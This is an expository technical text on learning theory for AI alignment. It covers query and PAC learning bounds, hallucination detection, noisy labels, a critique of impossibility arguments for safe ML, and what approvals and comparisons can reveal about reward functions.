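Gold's model requires the learner to identify the target eventually, but sets no limit on the number of examples this takes. Suppose n yes/no features describe each case, so there are 2ⁿ possible cases, and the target accepts exactly one. Each membership query answered "no" rules out only one candidate, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. For 20 features, that is 1,048,575 queries, and the average is about half a million. If the target were instead a cut-off on a numbered scale with 2²⁰ possible positions, each query could halve the version space, and 20 queries would be enough.

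Angluin's 1988 paper on queries compared membership queries with *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a whole rule. The teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a case on which the proposal and the target disagree. The "and" rules of the shop example can be learned from few counterexamples, even with 20 features and about 3.5 billion rules. The learner first proposes "reject everything", and the teacher has to reply with an accepted case. The learner then proposes the rule that requires every feature to match that case. Each further counterexample is another accepted case, which shows that at least one requirement is unnecessary and can be dropped. After at most 21 counterexamples, the proposal is correct.

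When each rule in the class accepts exactly one case, the number of queries needed depends on which rules the learner may propose. If it may propose only rules from the class, an unhelpful teacher can answer each wrong proposal with the case that the proposed rule accepts, which eliminates only that rule. If it may also propose "reject everything", the only possible counterexample is the case that the target rule accepts, so one query identifies the target.

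People usually can't answer equivalence queries. For example, no rater can check a reward model's score for every possible answer. Angluin showed that a learner can test its proposal on random cases instead. If the proposal passes, the learner can conclude only that it is probably right about most cases.

A helpful teacher, who knows the target and chooses which cases to label, can save the learner from searching. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the fewest labelled examples such a teacher needs to leave only the target in the version space, when the target is the hardest rule in the class to teach. For rules with exactly one accepted case, the teaching dimension is 1, because the teacher shows that case. For "and" rules over n features, it is n + 1. In the shop, the supervisor's four verdicts identified the "and" rule with as few examples as a teacher could have used. For a class containing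 all rules, the teacher has to label every case.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Shafer (2021) writes in the lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* that Gold's model was popular until Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in the 1980s. In Valiant's model, cases arrive at random from a fixed source, and the learner need not identify the rule exactly. It must, with probability at least 1 − δ, choose a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source.

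The sample bound takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the class has H rules, including the target, and the learner chooses any rule that fits. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with one random verdict with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent verdicts with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the verdicts is at most H × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

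m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

With ε and δ both at 5%, verdicts on 500 randomly drawn cases are enough to learn any of the 3.5 billion "and" rules over 20 features. The table compares three classes of rules over the same million or so cases.

| Hypothesis class, 20 features | Membership queries, worst case | Labels from a helpful teacher, worst case | Random labels that meet the PAC bound |
|---|---|---|---|
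| Exactly one accepted case | 1,048,575 | 1 | 338 |
| "And" rules | at least 1,048,575 | 21 | 500 |
| All rules | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |

For the class of all rules, the bound exceeds the number of possible cases, so it is useless, which is the no-free-lunch problem again. The 338 in the top row is misleading for a different reason. If every case is equally likely, 338 random verdicts have only about a 0.03% chance of including the accepted case. The learner will almost certainly see 338 negative examples and pick some rule that fits them. That rule errs on two cases in a million, which satisfies the guarantee, but the learner still can't identify the case the target accepts. High accuracy on the other cases is of little use if that case is the one instruction that makes a machine do something dangerous.

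The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the training cases. Suppose the learner's rule is wrong only about letters from customers who want no refund, and these are 4% of the training letters. Its error rate is 4%, within the 5% allowed. If such letters later become 60% of the total, its error rate rises to 60%, although neither the rule nor the supervisor has changed. In general, if no case is more than c times as common in use as it was in training, an error rate of ε in training can grow to at most cε in use. In this example, c is 15. If some kind of case appears in use but never occurred in training, no such c exists and the bound does not apply. RLHF makes the same-source assumption hard to satisfy, because its training is meant to change which answers the language model produces.

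### Producing valid answers without knowing the rule

A language model only has to produce good answers, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that this can be much easier than stating the rule behind them. For example, suppose the rule accepts either every whole number, negatives included, or every whole number from some point upwards. A learner that has seen the examples 3, 7 and 12 cannot tell whether the rule has a lower limit, and may never find out. But it can safely output 13, because every rule that fits the examples accepts 13.

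A theorem shows that for any countable class of rules that each accept infinitely many cases, some algorithm can use positive examples alone and eventually output only unseen cases that the target rule accepts. The algorithm does this by moving towards increasingly narrow candidate rules that fit the examples.

Identifying a rule can take far more examples than producing strings it accepts. Mansouri and colleagues give a class of rules that contains "accept every string of 0s and 1s" and, for each string shorter than some length ℓ, the rule that rejects only that string. To identify "accept every string" from positive examples, the learner has to see all 2^ℓ − 1 short strings. It needs no examples to produce accepted strings, since every rule in the class accepts all strings of length ℓ or more.

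This safety can make the learner's output less varied. In the number example, it never outputs anything below 3, even if the rule accepts every number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing to *mode collapse*, in which a trained model produces only a few kinds of output. So a model could earn approval for every answer and still have no rule for the cases it avoids. Those approvals would be little help in predicting what it would do if a user forced it into one of those cases.

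Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that feedback from a finite number of membership queries does not make generation possible for any additional class. With unlimited queries, a learner can identify any countable class, since it can ask about every case in turn and build its own informant, a complete list of cases with their labels.

### Detecting false statements

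Checking a model's answers is as hard as identification. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), Karbasi, Sous and colleagues treat the true statements as the target set and any output outside it as a hallucination. A detector receives true statements one by one and can check, for any given statement, whether the model would produce it. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

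A detector of false statements in a model's output, trained only on true statements, provably exists for exactly those countable classes that a learner can identify from positive examples. A learner that has identified the set of true statements can detect false ones by checking the model's outputs for any statement outside that set. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can run it on each candidate set as if that set were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains a false statement, and the true statements in the training data eventually rule out every candidate that omits one. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is the target.

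(Their introductory example is mistaken. Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as a class for which no detector exists. The largest-common-divisor learner described above identifies that class, so by their own theorem a detector does exist. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable class. The detector reports no hallucination until it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce, and from then on it reports that the model hallucinates. Every statement eventually appears with its label, so the detector will find a falsehood if the model produces any.

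Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for RLHF. It does support one part of the case for human feedback, which is that labelled errors can show that a rule is too broad. Ordinary training text consists mostly of things people chose to write, and without further assumptions, no number of acceptable examples can show this.

The theorem is much less reassuring about any actual set of ratings. The detector initially classifies every model as clean, so if a model produces one falsehood among a trillion statements, the detector will be wrong until someone labels that statement. The theorem assumes that raters eventually label every possible answer, but in practice they label only a tiny fraction. It also does not cover how to train a model to stop producing falsehoods once they have been detected.

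Every label must also be correct. If a rater marks one true statement as false and the model would produce that statement, the detector flags the model forever. If a rater marks the model's only falsehood as true and the statement never comes up again, the detector never finds it. Karbasi and colleagues leave wrong labels as an open problem.

### Wrong and partial labels

For the related problem of generation, Li and Zhang (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* that generation is still possible for every countable class if the learner receives finitely many wrong examples. If it receives infinitely many, generation remains possible for all countable classes only when the wrong examples' share of the data shrinks towards zero. However, Bai and colleagues constructed an uncountable class for which a single wrong example makes generation impossible.

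Human raters make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so the share of wrong labels does not shrink to zero as the data grows. But these theorems allow for an opponent who places the wrong examples as harmfully as possible, and ordinary carelessness does less damage. Suppose each yes/no label is wrong with probability 20%, independently of everything else. A rule that errs on a fraction e of cases then disagrees with a fraction 0.2 + 0.6e of the labels, so the target disagrees with 20% of them and a rule with a 5% error rate disagrees with 23%. The learner can no longer discard a rule after one disagreement, and it needs more data to tell these two rules apart because the gap between them is three percentage points, down from five with correct labels. With enough labels, the target still disagrees with fewer of them than any rule that errs more than a little.

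That calculation depends on the labelling errors being independent. If friendly greetings always sway the shop's supervisor, more labels only strengthen the evidence for a rule that rewards such greetings.

Labels can also be correct but incomplete. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied learning from pairs of cases in which the rule accepts one case and rejects the other, but the learner is not told which. A rule and its exact opposite produce the same pairs, so no learner can tell them apart.

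Pairs of one accepted and one rejected case, without labels showing which is which, sometimes cope with errors better than positive examples do. Suppose each candidate rule rejects exactly one case. Every correct pair must contain that case, so a learner can recognise wrong pairs by its absence and tolerate any finite number of them. With positive examples alone, a single error can defeat the learner, because an opponent supplying the examples can include the rejected case among the accepted ones. Li and colleagues prove that no two rules can be told apart if the number of wrong pairs can grow without limit, however slowly. The usual comparisons in RLHF carry more information than these pairs because the rater indicates which answer is better.

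Most of this work assumes that the data come from a rule in the class, apart from some errors. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) notes that earlier models of noise and feedback all keep a target and limit how far the data depart from it. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops the assumption completely. It shows that for any generating algorithm, some source of data makes the algorithm fail almost every time at infinitely many sample sizes. It restores fast learning for finite classes by assuming that the source covers everything accepted by at least one rule in the class. Human approval may not follow any rule a designer has included, so these weaker assumptions probably fit real ratings better.

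### Do such theorems make alignment impossible?

Gold's theorem rules out only a learner that succeeds on every rule in a very rich class, for every possible order of examples. Many writers took it to be the mathematical form of an argument, described by Johnson (2004), that children must be born with knowledge specific to language because they receive no negative examples and yet learn their language rather than a broader one. The theorem does not establish this conclusion, because a child may start with a narrower class of rules, and that restriction need not be specific to language.

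Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The paper begins with an argument for this that Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behaviour. To teach a rule, they must provide examples that mark out its boundaries, but they could choose those examples only if they already had the complete rule.

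The weak step in Yao's argument is the demand for comprehensive examples. The 500 random verdicts in the table cover less than 0.05% of the cases, but they are enough to find a nearly correct "and" rule. The supervisor can give these verdicts without being able to state the rule, since recognising a bad reply is often easier than defining one. Yao's demand would be justified if the learner considered all possible rules, but useful learners consider only some of them.

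Yao adds five mathematical arguments. One is that safe policies (a policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs) have zero volume in the space of a neural network's possible parameters, so a search will never find one. The proof sketch relies on a small change that turns a safe policy into an unsafe one. Such a change exists for a policy on the border of safety. But on a bounded range of inputs, small changes to a network's parameters cause only small changes in its outputs, so a policy that is safe by a clear margin has safe neighbours on every side. Yao's own experiment also suggests that the volume is greater than zero. Of 50,000 random linear policies, generated without training, 0.372% (about one in 270) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%.

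A related argument, based on counting functions, does not show that a safe function is hard to build. It assumes that only one of the 2^(2^m) yes/no functions on m binary inputs is safe, which makes the safe fraction tiny. The same count applies to addition, yet engineers build adding circuits. Most tasks also allow many safe answers, so there is no reason to expect only one safe function.

Yao also proves that checking whether an arbitrary policy is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. Roughly, one bad input proves a policy unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that can always confirm a safe one. Although this is a serious obstacle to a universal checker, developers need to check only the system they have built, and they can choose a design that makes checking easier. Yao answers that a capable AI may seek out its own worst cases. This is a good reason to distrust average performance, but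 it doesn't prove that every capable system is unsafe or impossible to check.

The paper argues less convincingly that safety rules are too numerous to store and that training for capability generally works against safety. Both arguments depend on claims about real rules and real training that Yao asserts without measuring. The paper is also inconsistent about its conclusion. It opens by calling safe machine learning logically impossible, but its discussion of the implications begins "This is not a declaration of impossibility" and offers three ways forward, including systems with limited capabilities that people can verify.

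Yao's argument about rare disasters is the most convincing. A developer needs about three million random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens once in a million cases. The PAC bound has the same weakness, as the class with one accepted case showed. But as the table also shows, a teacher who knows the dangerous case can convey it with one label. Raters can reject a description of a disaster that has never happened, just as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator. This works only for disasters that somebody thinks to describe, and Yao's estimate of the data required still applies to the rest.

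## What approvals and comparisons reveal about a reward function

The rules considered so far only sort cases into accepted and rejected. An agent choosing between two acceptable actions, or deciding whether a risk is worth taking, also needs a reward function, which specifies how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that a rater has a reward function and that the learner knows exactly how the rater turns rewards into answers. Real raters are harder to interpret and sometimes wrong, but even this ideal rater's answers can fail to distinguish between reward functions that differ in important ways.

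### Three outcomes and a threshold

A rater who approves any outcome worth more than 5 will reject A and B and approve C, whether the three outcomes are worth (0, 4, 6) or (4, 0, 6). B is better than A in the first case and worse in the second, so the rater's answers don't determine which of the two a learner should pick when C is unavailable. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because each answer shows only whether an outcome is worth more than 5.

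Another rater with a different threshold could distinguish (0, 4, 6) from (4, 0, 6). Someone who approves anything worth more than 3 would approve B and reject A under the first, and do the reverse under the second. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) considers how to rank items from such ratings when the learner does not know each user's threshold. Its algorithm keeps the items in ordered groups and has the user rate an item from a middle group, so each answer rules out about half of the places the threshold could be.

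Even a complete ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. Both sets of values rank C first, B second and A last. Now suppose an agent can either have B for certain or toss a fair coin between A and C. The toss is worth 5 on average, which is better than B if B is worth 1 and worse if B is worth 9. A rater's perfect ranking of the three outcomes doesn't show which option is better, and agents face choices like this whenever their actions have uncertain results.

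Now suppose the rater is inconsistent in a known way, and approves an outcome worth r with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − 5))

This is the *logistic* curve that reward models use for comparisons, with the threshold in place of the second answer. After asking about each outcome many times, the learner finds approval rates of 27%, 50% and 73%. Solving for r gives r = 5 + ln(P / (1 − P)), so the outcomes are worth about 4, 5 and 6. B is halfway between A and C, so getting B for certain is exactly as good as the coin toss, which the learner could not work out from the perfect ranking.

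The conclusion depends on the noise model as much as on the data. Suppose instead that the rater always knows whether an outcome is worth more or less than 5 but presses the wrong button 27% of the time, and chooses at random when it is worth exactly 5. The same three approval rates now show only that A is below 5, B is at 5 and C is above 5. The values could be (0, 5, 6), which would make B better than the toss, or (4, 5, 100), which would make B much worse. The table includes a third noise model, with a lopsided curve.

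| Noise model | A (27%) | B (50%) | C (73%) | Sure B, or a coin toss between A and C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4 | 5 | 6 | Equally good |
| Lopsided: P = e^(−e^(−(r − 5))) | 4.73 | 5.37 | 6.16 | The toss is slightly better |
| Wrong button 27% of the time | below 5 | 5 | above 5 | Undetermined |

The learner has to know the size of the noise as well as its shape. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of unknown width, which may vary from answer to answer. Comparisons alone then cannot determine the values or the widths, because multiplying all of them by the same number does not change any choice. Asking whether an answer's value is above each of two known thresholds solves the problem. For example, if 50% of judgements put an answer above 7 and 84% put it above 5, its average value is 7. Since 84% of a bell curve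 lies above the point one standard deviation below the average, the standard deviation is 2.

### Which differences matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general way to analyse such examples. For each source of data, it groups together the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, however much the learner collects. The data can identify which group contains the true reward function, but not which function in that group is the true one.

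Each use of a reward function also divides reward functions into groups that give the same result. If the use is to choose an action, reward functions that lead to the same action are in the same group. The data are sufficient for a use if reward functions that the data can't distinguish always give the same result. In symbols, if f(R) is the data that reward function R produces and g(R) is the result of using it, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

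The rewards (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10) produce the same complete ranking. This does no harm if the agent only has to pick one of the three outcomes, because it picks C either way, but it matters if the agent may have to choose between B and the coin toss. So whether a kind of feedback is ambiguous depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues also point out that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous. Training a larger reward model on the same ranking would not reveal the value of B, although the model's inductive bias would still lead it to some number.

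### Moving reward between steps

Many tasks take several steps, and the reward function gives each step a number. Skalse and colleagues use the standard model, where an agent in some *state* takes an *action* and moves to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A complete run is an *episode*. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, with the weight shrinking by a factor γ at each step.

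Suppose a writing assistant first makes an outline, then either writes the article or gives up, and γ is 0.9. The original reward function gives 0 for the outline, 10 for the article and 0 for giving up. Let the state "outline finished" have a *potential* of 10, and every other state a potential of 0. The new reward for each step is the original reward plus γ times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one. The reward for making the outline changes by 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for either writing the article or giving up changes by 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.

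| Episode | Original rewards | Original total | New rewards | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, then article | 0, 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9, 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| Outline, then give up | 0, 0 | 0 | 9, −10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |

One reward function appears to value articles and the other outlines, but they agree about every complete episode. This change is called *potential shaping*. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the new reward for a step from s to s′ is

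R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which makes the new total the old total minus Φ(start). Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

The two reward functions are interchangeable for an engineer who wants good articles. But the new one would mislead someone who reads it to find out what the rater cares about, because it gives 9 for an outline and nothing for the article. If an engineer copied the 9 for outlines into another system without the −10 for giving up, that system could earn the same total by making an outline and stopping.

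### Exact scores, noisy comparisons and perfect comparisons

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data cannot determine about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. In the table, "noisy" means that the probability of choosing one episode over another follows the logistic curve with known sharpness, and a "fragment" is any part of an episode. None of the kinds of data listed determines the rewards for steps that can't occur in the environment.

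| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Exact totals of complete episodes | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
| Perfect comparisons of complete episodes | The same shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and sometimes more |
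| Perfect comparisons of fragments | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and, in some environments, any distortion that keeps their order and leaves zeros at zero |
| Perfect comparisons of gambles between complete episodes | The same shaping, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward function completely because the rater can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which is worth 0. With a sharpness of 1, a step that the rater prefers to the empty fragment 73% of the time has a reward of 1. These comparisons would distinguish the two reward functions for the writing assistant. The rater would prefer an outline to the empty fragment half the time under the original function and about 99.99% of the time under the new one.

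The same method applies to single approvals, which the list does not include. If a logistic rater has a known threshold, the approval rate for an episode determines its total reward, so unlimited approvals are as informative as exact scores. If the rater makes no errors in applying the threshold, approvals give less information than even a ranking.

A noisy rater can tell the learner more than a perfect one. A perfect rater chooses the better episode every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 10. A logistic rater chooses it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10, so the learner can estimate the difference from how often the rater makes mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to the size of the difference, as in the wrong-button example, are useless for this.

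Measuring differences this way requires the rater to judge the same pair repeatedly, and large differences require a very large number of judgements. A logistic rater makes one mistake in about 22,000 answers when the difference is 10, and one in about 60,000 when it is 11. Companies that train language models can't ask this many questions about each pair of answers, so the reward model has to pool judgements about similar answers, and its estimates again depend on its inductive bias.

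Perfect comparisons can also reveal spacing when episodes have different lengths. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1 + γ. If γ is 0.9, taking the first action twice is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. A perfect rater reports a tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another example, only one step in the environment has a nonzero reward. A perfect rater's answers then show that this reward is positive but not how large it is.

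If the environment stays the same, exact totals are enough to find the best policy, and so is either kind of noisy comparison. Perfect comparisons are not always enough when actions have random results, for the same reason that a ranking did not settle the choice between B and the coin toss.

These results assume that the rater compares everything with everything else. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are comparable only between items connected by a chain of similar comparisons. If raters compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, adding 100 to the score of every poem changes no prediction, and the learner can't tell whether a user who would be happy with either should get a poem or a program. Approvals avoid this problem if the rater applies the same threshold to both.

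### When the environment changes

Developers often learn a reward function in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another. Suppose that in the simulator an action leads to X half the time and to Y half the time, with true rewards of 4 and 6, so its average reward is 5. A learner whose data reveal only this average could settle on rewards of 104 and −94, which also average 5, and the mistake would do no harm in the simulator. But if X comes up 60% of the time in the real environment, the true rewards average 4.8 there and the learned rewards average 24.8. Rewards of 4,980 and −4,970 would fit the simulator data equally well but average 1,000 in the real environment.

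Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. For any set of average rewards, one for each action in each state, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and has those averages in the new environment wherever the probabilities have changed, however slightly. Where the probabilities are the same, its averages are correct. The learned reward can therefore be arbitrary wherever the new environment differs from the old one.

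The theorem applies to data that depend only on the expected results of actions. Expert demonstrations are the main example, and approvals of a decision before anyone knows how it turned out would also count. The theorem does not cover noisy judgements of complete episodes, because the rater sees whether X or Y happened and the approval rates for the two differ. Such judgements leave potential shaping undetermined, but that is harmless in a new environment too. They provide no information about steps that were impossible in training, so if those steps become possible, their learned reward depends on the learner's inductive bias.

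The theorem also requires that rewards can vary with the next state. If the learner assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and the action, X and Y have no separate rewards to distort. In the example, this learner would give the action a reward of 5 in both environments, which is off by only 0.2 in the new one.

However, this assumption does not make rewards learned from demonstrations safe to transfer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents a theorem about experts who choose better actions more often, following a rule like the logistic one. Two reward functions of this restricted kind produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. That average uses the old transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state with potential 10 and otherwise to a state with potential 0. With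 γ at 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to the action's reward. If the probability of reaching the first state rises to 90%, shaping would have to add 8.1 to leave behaviour unchanged, so the learned reward now undervalues the action by 3.6.

Economists deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the assumed reward is the payoff from replacing an engine, and the manager's other choices then determine the remaining rewards. If the assumed payoff is wrong, the recovered reward function will still reproduce the manager's past decisions, but it may mispredict decisions under different conditions.

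Kang also examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to separate the reward from the potential during training. It recovers a transferable reward if four conditions hold: the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic results, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the ambiguity returns. Real applications will rarely meet all four, although data from several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards.

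### One yes/no label per episode

All of this assumes unlimited data. Other researchers have asked how quickly an agent can learn to behave well when it receives only one yes/no label at the end of each episode. A person can easily check whether a robot has folded a pile of clothes properly, for example, but would struggle to score each movement of its arms.

In Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, the agent describes each episode with a known list of features, and the probability of a "yes" is a logistic function of a weighted sum of these features. The agent doesn't know the weights. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

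1. Estimate the weights from all the labels so far.
2. Add a bonus to the predicted approval rate of episodes that the agent knows little about.
3. Find the policy with the highest predicted approval rate, bonus included, and follow it for one episode.
4. Record the episode and its label.

The bonus makes the agent try unfamiliar behaviour, which either turns out to be good or provides useful information. Chatterji and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the number of approvals the agent is expected to lose by not following the best policy from the start. After N episodes, the regret is at most proportional to √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√N, so four times as many episodes roughly halve it.

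Finding the best policy in step 3 can take too much computation for the algorithm to be practical. Chatterji and colleagues therefore give a second, efficient algorithm, but it requires that the features add up over the steps of an episode and that the agent can explore all of them. Its regret over N episodes grows like N^(2/3), so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes.

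This agent maximises approvals, which may not maximise reward. Suppose it can choose between a guaranteed total reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 3. With the threshold at 0, the guaranteed total gets a "yes" 88% of the time and the gamble only 75% of the time, because going from 2 to 6 adds little to a probability of approval that is already high. The agent therefore chooses the guaranteed total, even though its average reward is lower.

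Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study an agent that uses yes/no labels to learn the rewards and then maximises the rewards themselves. They divide each episode of H steps into m equal segments, and the rater gives each segment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The regret of their algorithm also grows like √K over K episodes, but the bound contains the factor

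e^(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. For episodes of 20 steps with rewards of up to 1, this factor is about 22,000 with one label per episode, 148 with two labels and 12 with four. Du and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size.

The reason is the same as for large differences between episodes. If almost every segment deserves a high score, the rater almost always says yes, and only the rare "no" shows which segments are better. Shorter segments have smaller totals, so the answers are less predictable and therefore more informative. When the rater gives the sum of the rewards in each segment instead of a yes or no, dividing the episode into more segments hardly helps. A rater who gives yes/no answers could presumably get some of the benefit of shorter segments by announcing a higher threshold as the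 agent improves, so that the answer isn't almost always yes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the lower bound to problems where states and actions are described by features because there are too many to list. The exponential factor remains. Scores with more than two levels give the learner more information per episode. For such scores, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, prove that regret again grows roughly like √N when the agent knows how its actions affect the environment. Their bound still grows exponentially with the size of the unknown weights. In their grid-world simulations, they left these constants out of the exploration bonus and the agent still learned good policies, so the worst case may be much worse than the typical one.

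A learner may need more data when it receives feedback only on whole episodes, even if that feedback is a numerical score. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from such scores if a single distribution of experience covers the situations that any policy could reach. It also proves that in some problems, learning from whole-episode scores requires exponentially more data than learning from scores for each step.

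*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers an agent that must learn from a fixed set of past episodes. Its lower bound uses a task with two actions at each of H steps, one slightly better than the other, and a single high or low outcome at the end. If there are 100 steps, and the better action is worth 0.75 and the other 0.25, choosing correctly at one step raises the chance of the high outcome by half a percentage point. If the actions in the past episodes were chosen at random, the agent would need about 160,000 episodes before this effect was twice its standard error.

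### Acting well without recovering the reward

An agent may need much less information to act well than to recover the reward function. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) considers preferences from people whose noise curve the learner does not know, and calls recovering the true reward in this situation "difficult, if not impossible". Its algorithm instead estimates only which of two policies is better, not by how much, and uses that estimate to improve the policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps a score for each answer but allows any noise curve that never falls as the score difference rises, and fits the curve and the policy together.

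Neither method overcomes every gap in the data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if raters also overlook things or fall back on default answers, comparison rates alone can't separate their values from these habits.

When the ambiguity is known, one can choose a policy that does reasonably well under every reward function that fits the feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes measuring how much performance an application could lose because of the ambiguity, then maximising performance under the worst reward function that fits. If (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10) are the only candidates, this approach chooses the coin toss, which is worth 5 under both, over B, which could be worth only 1. The choice depends on how one measures performance. Minimising the largest possible regret would favour neither option,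 because that regret is 4 for both.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) separates imitating an expert from recovering the expert's reward function when learning from demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the difference between the expert's behaviour and the imitator's, measured by a standard statistical distance, shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but this measure of error ignores any change in the weights that would not affect behaviour. The result is good evidence that an agent can imitate an expert from limited data, but it does not guarantee that the agent will find the expert's own weights.

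Sometimes acting well requires information that the comparisons don't contain. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that if anonymous raters choose each of two answers half the time, every rater might be undecided, or half might always prefer one answer and half the other. In the first case, it makes little difference which answer an assistant gives. In the second, the assistant could please everyone by finding out which answer each user prefers, but the 50% rate doesn't show whether this is worth doing. The same rate is also consistent with raters whose real opinion is neither option.

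A similar problem arises when each rater has several goals, such as accuracy and brevity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that comparisons cannot identify the separate goals in its model, even when they determine every choice probability. With two goals, it may be impossible to tell which is which, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of goals fit equally well. A reward model learned this way could predict preferences well, but a developer who wanted to give accuracy more weight would not know which part of the model to change.

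## When the rater's own reasoning is unknown

In the last section, the learner knew exactly how the rater turned rewards into answers, but nobody knows this about a real person. Suppose a rater tends to approve confident answers and reject hesitant ones. The rater may like confidence for its own sake, or may want true answers but be unable to check them, and so take confidence as a sign of truth, as many people do with doctors and mechanics.

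Approvals alone can't show which values and beliefs produced them. Suppose one rater values a confident answer at 3.6 and a hesitant one at 1.6, whether or not they are true. Another values a true answer at 4 and a false one at 0, and believes that 90% of confident answers are true but only 40% of hesitant ones. For this second rater, a confident answer is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average and a hesitant one 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If both raters turn worth into approvals in the same way, they will have the same approval rate for each kind of answer. So will a third rater who values a false answer at 4 and a true one at 0, and believes that 90% of confident answers and 40% of hesitant ones are false.

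| Rater | Confident, truth unknown | Hesitant, truth unknown | Confident, known to be false | Hesitant, known to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes confidence | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Wants truth, trusts confidence | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Wants falsehood, distrusts confidence | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4 | 0 |

Questions the rater can already answer would distinguish the truth-seeker from the other two, but only if the learner knows which questions those are. The learner can't find this out from the approvals, because they don't record what the rater knows.

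### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave this problem its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. The learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from that behaviour.

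Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. The supervisor in the shop approves replies that offer a refund to customers who asked for one, but also says "yes" to 110 because of its friendly greeting. This supervisor could be any of the following people.

| Values | Planner | The "yes" to 110 |
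|---|---|---|
| Wants replies that follow the refund rule | Applies the rule, with lapses when a greeting is friendly | A mistake |
| Wants nothing | Gives these verdicts out of habit | Neither right nor wrong |
| Wants to give exactly these verdicts | Always does what it wants most | Correct |
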